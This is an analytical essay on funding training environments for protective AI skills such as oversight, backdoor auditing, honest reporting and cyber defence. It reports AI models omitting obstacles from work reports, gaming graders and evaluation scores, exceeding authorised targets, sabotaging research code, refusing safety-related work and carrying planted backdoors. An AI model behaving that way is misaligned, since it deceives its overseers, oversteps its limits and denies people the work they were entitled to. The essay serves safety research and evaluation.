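Public fact-checking is the task that most clearly lacks a buyer because, as with checking published science, most of the people a correction helps will never pay for it. People also don't try to fix shared mistakes they don't know they are making. Forethought suggests collecting datasets of identified errors to help build systems that prevent big mistakes. A builder can also grade how well a system checks claims against evidence, at least where the evidence is settled. BlueDot would add detecting networks of fake accounts and finding reliable sources on contested topics. A builder can grade detection by planting fake accounts, but grading the choice of sources requires a judgement about which ones deserve trust.

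Governments have money to pay for policy advice, but they may not want to hear that a favoured plan will fail, and the results often arrive after the minister has left office. The lack of a way to grade the advice is a bigger obstacle here than a lack of buyers. The same is true of personal advice, which users readily pay for, because the easiest thing to measure is whether they liked it.

Much of the current support comes from research bodies and charities. The Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit, ran a fellowship in 2025 on AI for human reasoning. Such fellowships mainly pay people to develop tools, which can reach the public without any lab changing how it trains its models. Chandak and colleagues, several of them at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, released their questions, code and models for free, and thank Thinking Machines for research credits. Amazon employees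 worked on *AlphaBet*. Because commercial and public research overlap here, a funder should check whether a proposed project would happen without its money.

A subsidy would probably be best spent on questions that a program can grade but that no trader or company cares about, such as disease outbreaks in poor countries or the effects of local policies. Generating them automatically should cost much less than the $200 to $2,000 that labs usually pay for a task. Once a new model's training text covers the events, the questions test its memory, so paying for a pipeline that keeps producing new ones would be better than paying for a fixed set. The news articles used to write the questions may cost more in future, because Reuters, the Associated Press and many other established news organisations have stopped the free archive that Chandak and colleagues relied on from copying their articles.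 A funder might therefore have to buy licences before paying for any tasks.

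## Overseeing AI systems

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it has done or is likely to do. Other AI systems increasingly do this checking, because models produce far more work than people can read. Frontier labs are the main customers for environments that teach oversight, and they often build these environments too. They also own the models being checked, so a lab that trains a better checker may find that its own next product isn't ready to sell.

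This gives the lab mixed motives. Its engineers want to find faults early, when they are easier to fix, but a company about to launch a model has less reason to look for them. Even without bad faith, a lab choosing among many possible tests may favour those its models do well on. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%. About three hours later the figure was 2%, and the previous model's rate had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. That may well be true, but the company had revised its own results, and readers had to trust its explanation.

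### Four oversight tasks and their graders

As with planted intrusions, most oversight tasks become gradable if the builder plants a fault.

| Task | What the builder knows in advance | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing AI-written code | Where the planted fault is | Whether the reviewer finds it and passes sound code |
| Auditing a model | Which flaw the builder trained into it | Whether the auditor identifies the flaw |
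| Checking reports of completed work | What the agent did, from a full log | Whether the reviewer spots false claims and omissions |
| Judging safety research | Which proposal experts preferred, or how an experiment turned out | Whether the model makes the same choice or predicts the result |

Auditing Sabotage Bench, a code-review benchmark, contains nine machine-learning codebases and altered versions of them that produce misleading results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an advanced model at the time, repaired 42% of the sabotage, according to PulseAugur's *AI safety research faces sabotage risk as auditors fail to detect flaws*.

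The ratio of sound to faulty code in an environment matters a great deal. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound changes. If half the changes in the environment are faulty, about 95% of its alarms are correct. In real work, where perhaps 1% of changes are faulty, it would flag 90 faulty changes and 495 sound ones out of every 10,000, and engineers might soon stop reading its alarms. A builder should include mostly sound code or penalise false alarms heavily.

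A builder makes an auditing task by training a model to misbehave and asking an auditor to find out how. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests such an exercise in *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*. One team gives a model a backdoor, which is behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, and another team tries to find it with full access to the model's weights. AISI wants researchers to use the most varied set of flawed models possible. An auditor that practised on only a few might learn to recognise one builder's habits.

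Reports of completed work are easy to check if the environment's builder controls the obstacles. For example, a task might need a data file that does not exist. The log shows whether the agent looked for the file, and the grader checks whether its final report mentions the problem. The reward for an honest report has to be separate from the reward for finishing, or a model that admits failure will always score below one that hides it. Current models still omit known obstacles when reporting their work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as writing that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol were more likely to do this than GPT-6 Astra.

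Reinforcement-learning environments are especially hard to build for safety research. The builder can grade some answers against experimental results, but many questions in the field concern future systems, and the builder can grade those only against experts' opinions.

### The labs' own reasons to pay

A model that cheats in training is likely to cheat customers too. In November 2026 thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* collected users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, most of which were negative. The blogger complains that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models pleasant to work with, and said it would prioritise this. The episode shows how customers' annoyance can set a lab's agenda, although a blogger's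 collection of reactions is not a survey.

Good behaviour also helps labs sell their models. Incidents take up staff time, drive away customers and give regulators a reason to intervene. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises that the previous model went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and the new one never did.

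Labs also use their own models heavily. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* warns that models may come to write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow, which would make it very hard to tell whether the models were acting as intended. If a lab's agents fake an experimental result, the lab wastes computing and may build its next model on a false finding.

In the earlier model of a lab's decision, s is the share of the benefit that a lab can turn into revenue. It is probably high for ordinary cheating, so a charity that paid for more tasks against cheating would mostly be saving labs money. Still, the incentive does not work equally well at every lab. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, measured how often models exploited gaps in the scoring across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according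 to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Google can afford any environment on the market, so the gap must come from priorities, know-how or the compromises made in a particular model. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score, yet its users were the ones complaining, so the scenarios evidently miss some of what bothers people.

### What customers do not ask for

A lab bears only part of the loss when its agent damages someone else's systems. It may lose customers or face a lawsuit, but the victim's staff do most of the cleanup. OpenAI built its new evaluation, which protects outsiders, without a subsidy, but it did so after an incident, when the danger was already public. Labs have less incentive to prevent harms that haven't yet embarrassed anyone.

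Independent evaluators need tests that a lab has not trained on. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training. This matters because a perfect score on a familiar kind of test may show only that training worked for that kind of test. A lab has some reason to pay for a test it can use privately, but much less to pay for one that outsiders control and whose results they may publish.

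Labs sometimes help outsiders. Anthropic has released an open-source version of a deliberately flawed model from one of its auditing exercises so that others can practise on it. Gray Swan says it funds its own public assessments and keeps editorial control, but it also develops safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates. Public bodies also test models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to take part in safety-related work.

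Rare failures have the weakest private demand, because hardly any customer sees them. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, a customer who gives it 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. A clean test says little about such failures. When a model passes n independent trials without a single failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

at the usual 95% level of confidence. Three hundred clean trials therefore leave room for a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day in a product that handles a million tasks. OpenAI's amended system card accepts the general point, stating that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

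Rare failures are also difficult to train against. An algorithm that compares eight attempts learns nothing if all eight are fine, so a builder has to create situations where the failure is common. According to AISI, labs instead tend to fix each hackable environment after they notice the hack. AISI suspects that this leaves behind the hacks that are harder to notice.

### What AI researchers can fix when there is a score

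An experiment at Anthropic shows how much labs can do once a failure has a good test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to mitigate ten failures in five small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving away private information.

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read what the others had tried, wrote a short paper describing a new training method, and ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

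(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raised a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 would get 0.5 for closing half the gap to 1. The program combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them fails to improve. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks but did not improve the third would therefore score 0, compared with 1/3 under an ordinary average. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions did not count.

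For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. A funder who wants to reduce a particular failure should therefore pay for several dissimilar tests of it.

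For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

The contest favored the agents, because the people proposed an idea once and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison and suggest that people choose the benchmarks while agents search for methods.

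The agents each cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so running five agents for 48 hours cost under $1,000, not counting the chips. A monitor and a second review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a lab's real work. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best set of 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released, fully trained Opus 4.8. The audit covered only the ten failures, so the scores are weak evidence about other failures.

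Many of the benchmarks in the main experiment were publicly available. Anthropic's researchers used them and built on them, which modestly supports premise 5, that labs would use protective environments if somebody supplied them. But this was a research project, and there is no evidence that the same benchmarks were used to train a commercial model.

### What happens when only experts can judge

No such score exists for choosing which safety research to do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to make one from experts' preferences. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test has missed. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience marked the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal got marks from four of them, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their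 marks.

At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals answering the same question matched that of others 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose marks differed by at least two points. They estimate that an experienced researcher would choose the preferred proposal in 77% of these pairs.

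The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred choice 60% of the time. Every other model scored close enough to 50% that it could have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't rank models reliably. It does suggest that models have not gained this skill as they improved in general.

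The models made some of their errors by rewarding a proposal just for answering the question closely, even though they had the same instructions as the researchers not to do this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time.

Readers also disputed the comparison with people. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, could talk to one another, and were near chance until they did. An author of the paper agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion. So the 77% figure measures how well hurried experts agree,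 and nobody knows how often they were right.

### Missing buyers or missing graders

Labs badly want good research judgement because they are trying to automate their own research, so a shortage of buyers is unlikely to explain the poor scores on *TASTE*. The success of Chen and colleagues' agents suggests that the problem is grading, and so does *TasteVal* (2026). That study tested how well models choose experiments in eight AI research tasks with measurable outcomes, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much from its experimental computing as the best human expert on each task. Models can apparently learn to choose experiments well when they can see from the results whether they chose well.

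Labs may want judgement about making models more capable and care less about judgement in safety, but the two skills overlap. One LessWrong reader thought *TASTE* was almost the same as a benchmark of general research taste that Anthropic could then train towards. Whether that is right depends on how far skills carry over. If they overlap that much, labs have good reason to buy environments for safety judgement, and the explanation is again the graders rather than weak demand.

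Labs can pay experts for the labels needed to build a rough grader. In *TASTE*, four researchers covered each of the 45 questions, and each researcher spent two and a half hours on every five questions, for a total of 90 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, the labels would cost $13,500, or about $150 for each of the 92 pairs, which is less than a lab usually pays for a task. Labs could afford thousands of such pairs, but a model trained on them would also learn the experts' fashions and mistakes.

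Other sources of labels have similar problems. *SoundnessBench*, by Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), reuses peer reviewers' soundness scores for 1,099 machine-learning proposals, and reviewers also have limited time. *TastyBench* measures how quickly other papers cite a piece of work, but its creators suspect this measure is flawed because citations may not track quality.

Experimental results would be a more reliable way to grade at least part of the skill. Chen and colleagues' agents had to write up each method before seeing its score, and could not change the text afterwards. A builder could take two such write-ups, ask a model which method worked better, and check the answer against the recorded scores. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast whether a method will work. These comparisons would cover methods that take half an hour to test, but would not show which research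 will matter for a system that does not exist yet.

The problem is different for reviewing code and detecting planted flaws or dishonest reports. Graders for these tasks exist, and labs have good reasons to use them privately. But there are no buyers for versions that outside evaluators can run, or for versions that test for failures too rare to trouble customers.

### How far the labs' own checks go

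The evaluation group METR has examined the results of private provision more closely than most outsiders. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, and Anthropic gave it unpublished material for the review. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, and expected the company to revise the public version of its case.

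Anthropic's next report, in August, was 186 pages long and covered misalignment in high-stakes settings as well as automated research and weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The report disclosed several lapses by the company. Those thezvi lists in *Anthropic Risk Report* include agents that worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

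METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

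This is strong evidence that private checks fall short of what outsiders would want, at a lab that volunteers more than it has to. It is weaker evidence of a market failure, because Anthropic may have spent too little, or nobody may yet know how to rule out misalignment, however much they spend. METR's point about monitoring fits the first explanation better, because a company can buy more monitoring. Its doubts about detecting a higher risk fit the second, in which case more money would have to go into research before anyone could build useful tasks.

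### Where outside money comes in

Two government programmes already pay for such research. *AI Forge*, published in June 2026 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invites university teams to research how models work internally, how to keep them under control and how to make them robust to attack. DARPA runs the programme with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and offers the universities access to frontier models and computing. DARPA argues that these problems "lack immediate commercial payoff" and that private industry has therefore underfunded them. This is premise 3 almost word for word, though DARPA is also making the case for its own programme.

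DARPA wants to make these problems less risky to work on, to the point where frontier companies will invest in them. It doesn't expect to replace the labs' own spending. Eight frontier companies attended the workshop that helped choose the topics. Several topics in effect call for graders that don't yet exist. One is how to trace a failure to its cause when it appears only after a long series of interactions. Another is how to assess AI-generated science once it surpasses human expertise, including how to test whether the assessors are reliable. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months, which suits a field where tasks go out of date that fast. Its priorities are military, so a charity worried about civilian harms might choose different ones.

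In the research agenda for its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, AISI asks for flawed models to practise on, tests of oversight methods, and studies of what happens when developers fix reward hacks one at a time. Much of this is groundwork for reinforcement-learning environments. A lab could train on some of the flawed models AISI funds, and an independent evaluator could use others to test the lab.

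The same tasks can't be used both to train a model and to test it, because training on a test makes its results unreliable. A funder who pays for 500 planted-flaw tasks could give 400 to any lab that wants them and 100 to an outside evaluator such as METR or AISI. The lab would get free training tasks, and the evaluator could test whether the model's improvement extends to flaws the lab has never seen. The evaluator's tasks should come from different builders using different methods, because a model that has learned how one team hides flaws may otherwise do well on the test without having become better at finding other kinds.

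## Whether skills carry over between commercial, protective and harmful tasks

A model trained on one kind of task often improves on others. This transfer affects the case for subsidy in three ways.

- Training on commercial tasks may also teach protective skills. Premise 4 is that it doesn't teach them well enough to close the gap.
- Training on protective tasks may teach harmful skills, such as breaking into the systems a model has learned to defend. This is one of the risks in premise 6.
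- Training on protective tasks may make a model more capable in general. That would speed up AI as a whole, including the uses that make protection necessary.

### How Mythos Preview learned security

The best evidence against premise 4 is Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that the model's cyber capabilities were "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. The model nonetheless found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

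Anthropic's evidence is that the model also had record scores on coding tests. That is a correlation, and Anthropic has not published a comparison with a version trained less on coding. "Security tasks" is also a loose category, because some of the many bug fixes in ordinary coding data correct security flaws. The explanation is still plausible, since finding a memory error takes much the same careful reading as fixing any other bug.

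Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws. It is less clear that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding them. In May 2026 the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but spending on searching for them had also jumped. The model found one minor flaw in the heavily audited code of curl, a data-transfer tool, and raised four false alarms.

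Only one of the fifteen benchmarks, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence. It tests whether a model can use reports on attackers' methods to write rules that detect those methods in a system's logs. The index therefore provides good evidence that general training improved exploitation, but very little evidence about whether it taught models to read a small utility's logs or restore a hospital's records. If commercial training improves attack faster than this kind of defence, the case for subsidising that defence is stronger.

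The labs' purchases also suggest that transfer has limits. If Bugcrowd is right that leading model developers use its security environments, those developers presumably expect to gain something that ordinary coding tasks don't provide.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of one kind of training from general progress. Most published ones use small open models and test them on maths, code and puzzles, so they provide evidence about protective work only by analogy.

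Some studies found a lot of transfer. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained each model on one category of reasoning task and tested it on others. Training on games improved results by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on cognition tasks, even though the models had not become good at the games.

Results conflict on whether maths training helps with coding. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that maths training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. It also found that code training generally helped in other domains if the model had already learned to follow instructions. But in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), training on either maths or code significantly improved performance on the other.

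One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks transfer less well than others, and *Can One Domain Help Others?* partly supports this. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found the opposite for a task closer to oversight, picking the best of several candidate answers. Training a model to choose between maths answers also improved its choices between programs, while training on programs did little for maths. The paper attributes this partly to the tests used to grade programs, which give a less reliable training signal because they pass some faulty programs and fail some good ones. Transfer may therefore depend on the quality of the grader as well as the subject, which would help explain why the experiments disagree.

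*Breaking Barriers* (2025) measured how similar the reasoning in different domains is. The experimenters labelled each step in the models' reasoning by type, then compared how often each type occurred, using a measure called the Jeffreys divergence:

J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of steps of type i in one domain and qᵢ is the share in the other. Identical mixtures give zero. With two types of step, mixtures of 60:40 and 40:60 give about 0.16, and 70:30 and 30:70 give about 0.68.

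The divergence was 0.18 between maths and code, 0.29 between maths and knowledge-heavy tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-heavy tasks. Larger models did not transfer their gains better. One model with 7 billion parameters lost 0.4 percentage points on the kind of task it had trained on but gained 8.4 points on other kinds.

Responding to an attack on a hospital takes a lot of knowledge about particular equipment and routines, so coding practice may help less with that than with patching software. Nobody seems to have measured how much it helps with either task.

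*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) is the most relevant experiment for tasks that require judgement. It compared training with a verifier, which checks answers, and training with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Training on ordinary chat with a reward model improved maths and code nearly as much as maths training did, but gains on open-ended tasks levelled off under a verifier, whatever the prompts.

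More coding and maths environments are therefore unlikely to teach a model to give good advice. Labs can use reward models to train for good advice, but rewarding what people prefer can encourage flattery. Training on one skill can even make a model worse at another. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training, which scores answers only as right or wrong, made the model's confidence less accurate on new sets of questions.

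### How much transfer would make an environment unnecessary

Let t be the share of the possible improvement in a protective skill that commercial training already provides. A lab could estimate it by testing the model before training, after commercial training alone, and after training on both kinds of task:

t = (score after commercial training − starting score) / (score after both − starting score)

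If a model starts at 20%, reaches 50% with commercial training and reaches 60% with protective tasks added, commercial training accounts for 30 of the 40 points gained, so t is 75%. Chinese labs already make similar comparisons when they decide whose data to buy, but no lab seems to have published one for a protective skill.

Let V₀ be the benefit to society of the whole improvement, and suppose the benefit rises in proportion to the score. The protective environment then adds (1 − t)V₀. With C for the cost of building it and K for the cost of computing, it is worth having only if

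t < 1 − (C + K) / V₀

The 500 hospital tasks in the earlier example cost $1.7 million to build and train on. If V₀ is $20 million, they are worth that cost unless commercial training provides at least 91.5% of the improvement. If V₀ is $4 million, the threshold falls to 57.5%. So when a skill is valuable enough, it can be worth building an environment for it even if commercial training provides most of the improvement.

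However, benefits often don't rise in proportion to scores. A hospital might reject an agent that restores patient records correctly 90% of the time but accept one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. In that case, most of the value comes from the last few percentage points, and even 95% transfer would be too little. Lower scores are enough for finding flaws, because a model that finds half of them is already useful.

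A subsidised lead may also be short-lived. Forethought warns in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that market forces or better technology can overwhelm it.

### How close each defensive task is to attack

Anthropic says the capabilities that make a model dangerous in the wrong hands also make it valuable for finding and fixing flaws. Some defensive tasks rely on these capabilities much more than others.

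Finding flaws is the hardest protective skill to separate from attack, because attackers and defenders search the same code for the same mistakes. The next step, exploitation, is more dangerous. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the components of an attack and combine those into a complete one. But exploitation also helps defenders, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, which saves maintainers time. A builder who removes exploitation from an environment may therefore train a model whose reports are less reliable.

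Writing patches is easier to separate from attack skills. The builder of a training environment can supply the input that crashes the program, so the model doesn't have to find the flaw, and can reward only a complete repair. The model still has to understand how the flaw works, and it may learn to attack its own patch to check it. Attackers can also use a published patch to find the weakness in the old version, so faster patching helps only people who install the patches.

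Reading logs takes different skills from breaking into a system. A model trained to read logs would mainly help an attacker learn what defenders notice. A criminal could run the model on records of a practice attack and adjust the attack until the model stopped raising alarms. Someone running fake accounts could misuse in the same way a model trained to detect them. This is a real risk, but the criminal still needs a way into the target's system.

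An environment for training a defensive skill can be more dangerous than the skill itself. Hicks and colleagues recommend simulated attackers that vary and adapt, but a builder who trains such an attacker has created an agent that can carry out attacks. The builder could keep that agent private and share only recordings of its attacks, but a defender trained on recordings may fail against an attacker that responds to its defenses.

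Skill at restoring systems helps attackers the least. The model has to rebuild machines from clean backups in an order that keeps essential services running. A ransomware gang might learn which backups to destroy first, but such gangs already know that backups matter.

The harm a subsidy adds also depends on what models can already do. A model that already writes exploits would learn little about attack from a few hundred repair tasks. But if the builder publishes the tasks, someone could use them to train a weaker open model with no safeguards. Publication would make the environment a full public good, which is attractive for tasks on restoring systems but much less so for tasks on finding flaws.

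Labs can also restrict who uses a skill. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives qualifying security professionals access to advanced cyber capabilities with fewer automatic blocks. A bank's security team should qualify easily, but a rural water utility with no security specialist may not, so the utility would benefit more from skills that labs can safely offer to everyone.

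### The dispute over general capability

In November 2025, the LessWrong forum post *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that people who worry about AI should start more organisations. One reply came from habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. habryka expected the usual result to be "a bunch of vaguely safety-adjacent RL environments that get sold to big labs", and guessed that these would make things "largely worse". habryka was not confident of that, but was fairly confident that they wouldn't make things much better.

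Another commenter thought such environments were a net benefit but a poor use of time for people with deep knowledge of AI safety. Their reasons concern the effects of models behaving better in ordinary work.

- Today's models often write insecure code by accident, so a developer who caught a model doing it deliberately could not tell the difference. If accidents were rare, the deliberate case would stand out.
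- Models often make false statements about whether they have finished a task. If they did so less, a monitor could raise an alarm at every lie without overwhelming the people who check.
- Some of the training may reduce real misalignment, at least until models far surpass people. The commenter was unsure about this.
- Less flattery may help safety research more than it helps other AI research, because more of safety research depends on judgement. The commenter was unsure about this too.

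The commenter's main concern was that better-behaved models would make AI companies look more competent and less risky than they are, so the public might miss some early warnings. But the commenter expected companies to build the environments that most improve their image anyway, and pointed out that researchers can still train a model without the safety tasks to show what goes wrong.

A critic replied that environments vary widely in value and that most would become generic training data. The critic gave the example of an environment for navigating Wikipedia, which a builder might promote as a way to reduce hallucinations but which would mainly make models more capable. The critic was more interested in environments for training monitors, but did not promise to approve of them.

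Much of this disagreement is about what builders will make in practice. A start-up that depends on sales to labs has good reason to move from monitoring towards whatever improves models most. A funder who pays for a fixed specification can limit that shift, so the criticism applies more strongly to safety-minded start-ups than to grants with conditions.

The post's author knew of only two companies selling training data that had been founded by people from the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organisations promoting safety. habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two.

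### Telling protective skills from general ones

Forethought distinguishes applications by how close they are to the core of AI progress. A tool for automated negotiation is peripheral. It could speed up AI by attracting investment or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and the net effect is probably very small. Automating research in one field is closer to the core, because the methods may help automate research in other fields. In that case, Forethought would compare the benefit of having the application earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole arrived later. The answer depends on how dangerous one thinks faster AI progress is, which Forethought doesn't try to settle.

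BlueDot's test is whether a task removes an obstacle specific to safety work. This is a useful first filter, but a task can pass it and still teach general skills. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a small model to find cases that refute false mathematical statements, which is close to the protective task of finding the weak step in an argument. Reinforcement learning also raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 83% to 88%, while training it to imitate examples produced no gain.

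The ability to judge answers is even more directly useful for general tasks. A lab can have a model produce several answers and deliver the one its judge selects. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* trains models to make this selection. A checker built for safety could improve commercial products in the same way.

A small set of specialised donated tasks is unlikely to change the overall pace of AI noticeably, but a large programme of general reasoning tasks labelled as safety work might. If the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending bought a million tasks, 500 donated ones would add only 0.05%. They would add to the total if the lab is short of good tasks, but if it is short of computing power, they would displace other tasks that might have improved general capability just as much.

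### Which protective tasks pass

The table gives rough judgements, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Task | Does commercial training teach it? | Does it help attackers? | Does it speed up AI in general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in code | Largely | A lot | Somewhat |
| Repairing widely used code | Largely | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Spotting intrusions from incomplete logs | Probably in part | A little | Very little |
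| Restoring old or unusual systems | Probably in part | Very little | Very little |
| Forecasting neglected public questions | In part | Very little | A little |
| Checking AI agents' work for deception | In part | A little | Somewhat |
| Choosing which safety research to do | Not reliably | Very little | Possibly a lot |

Restoring unusual systems and reading incomplete logs pass all three tests most clearly. Forecasting disease outbreaks or the effects of local policies also passes, unless practice on the questions traders like already teaches the skill.

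Finding flaws fails the first two tests. Repairing common software does better on the second, but labs already pay for it. Models' poor scores on *TASTE* suggest that safety-research judgement passes the first test, but this skill may overlap heavily with choosing research that makes AI more capable.

The case for funding tasks that involve checking agents' work is less clear-cut. A good checker would help labs build better products, but it would also help them catch dangerous behaviour, and the LessWrong commenter's points about accidents and monitors apply here. By Forethought's comparison, these tasks are probably worth funding, especially when they target rare failures that customers don't notice. A funder could reduce the general benefit to labs by avoiding tasks that mostly reward better answers.

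These preferences conflict with labs' desire for practice that carries over to as much other work as possible. A researcher at one of the newer model developers told Barber and Denain that tasks should be similar to one another and "leverage common skills". Skills from the protective tasks that pass all three tests carry over the least, so labs may be the least willing to use computing power to train on them.

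## Grants and prizes for protective environments

A funder can pay someone to try to build a protective environment, which is push funding, or pay only once it is built, which is pull funding. Grants are push funding. Pull funding includes prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet.

To award a grant well, a foundation has to know who can do the work. It can run a prize without knowing that, but it has to define success precisely enough for judges to recognise it.

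### When a prize makes sense

Delaney's July 2026 essay *AI safety prizes* recommends prizes where nobody can predict the winner and a solution is easy to verify. Applicants often know things about their own chances that they cannot credibly tell a funder, and a prize lets them act on that knowledge. The best person to build a task on restoring an old hospital scanner may be a technician who has repaired one for years but whom no foundation would think to approach.

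Finding a hidden flaw in a model is also easy to verify. Delaney mentions a $50,000 competition, run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, to work out the secret trigger in an openly released model. Delaney also suggests a prize for a supervisor, built on a weak model, that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with some minimum reliability and within a computing budget. Research on how to grade good judgement suits a grant better than a prize, because nobody can yet specify what a finished grader would look like.

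Prizes shift risk from the funder to the builder. If n equally good entrants compete for a prize of P, each can expect to win

P / n

on average, and it makes no financial sense to spend more than that on an entry. With 20 entrants, a $100,000 prize justifies spending $5,000 each, enough for about five tasks at $1,000. People who can't afford to lose even that will stay out. Prizes also discourage entrants from sharing early results, so several teams may solve the same problem separately. Delaney suggests smaller prizes along the way for teams that publish what they have learned, or combining prizes with grants.

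Delaney also argues that paying later is cheaper, because a funder can invest the money in the meantime and perhaps more than double it. A reader of the essay pointed out that this works only if the funder expects better returns than the entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, £2 million next year is worth no more to an entrant than £1 million today.

Another reader proposed paying much later. Ten successive juries would judge each of ten years, and each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done the most to make things go well that year, at a total cost of $1 billion. This might suit research whose value takes years to appear, but someone who built an environment that stays useful for one year would wait a long time for the money.

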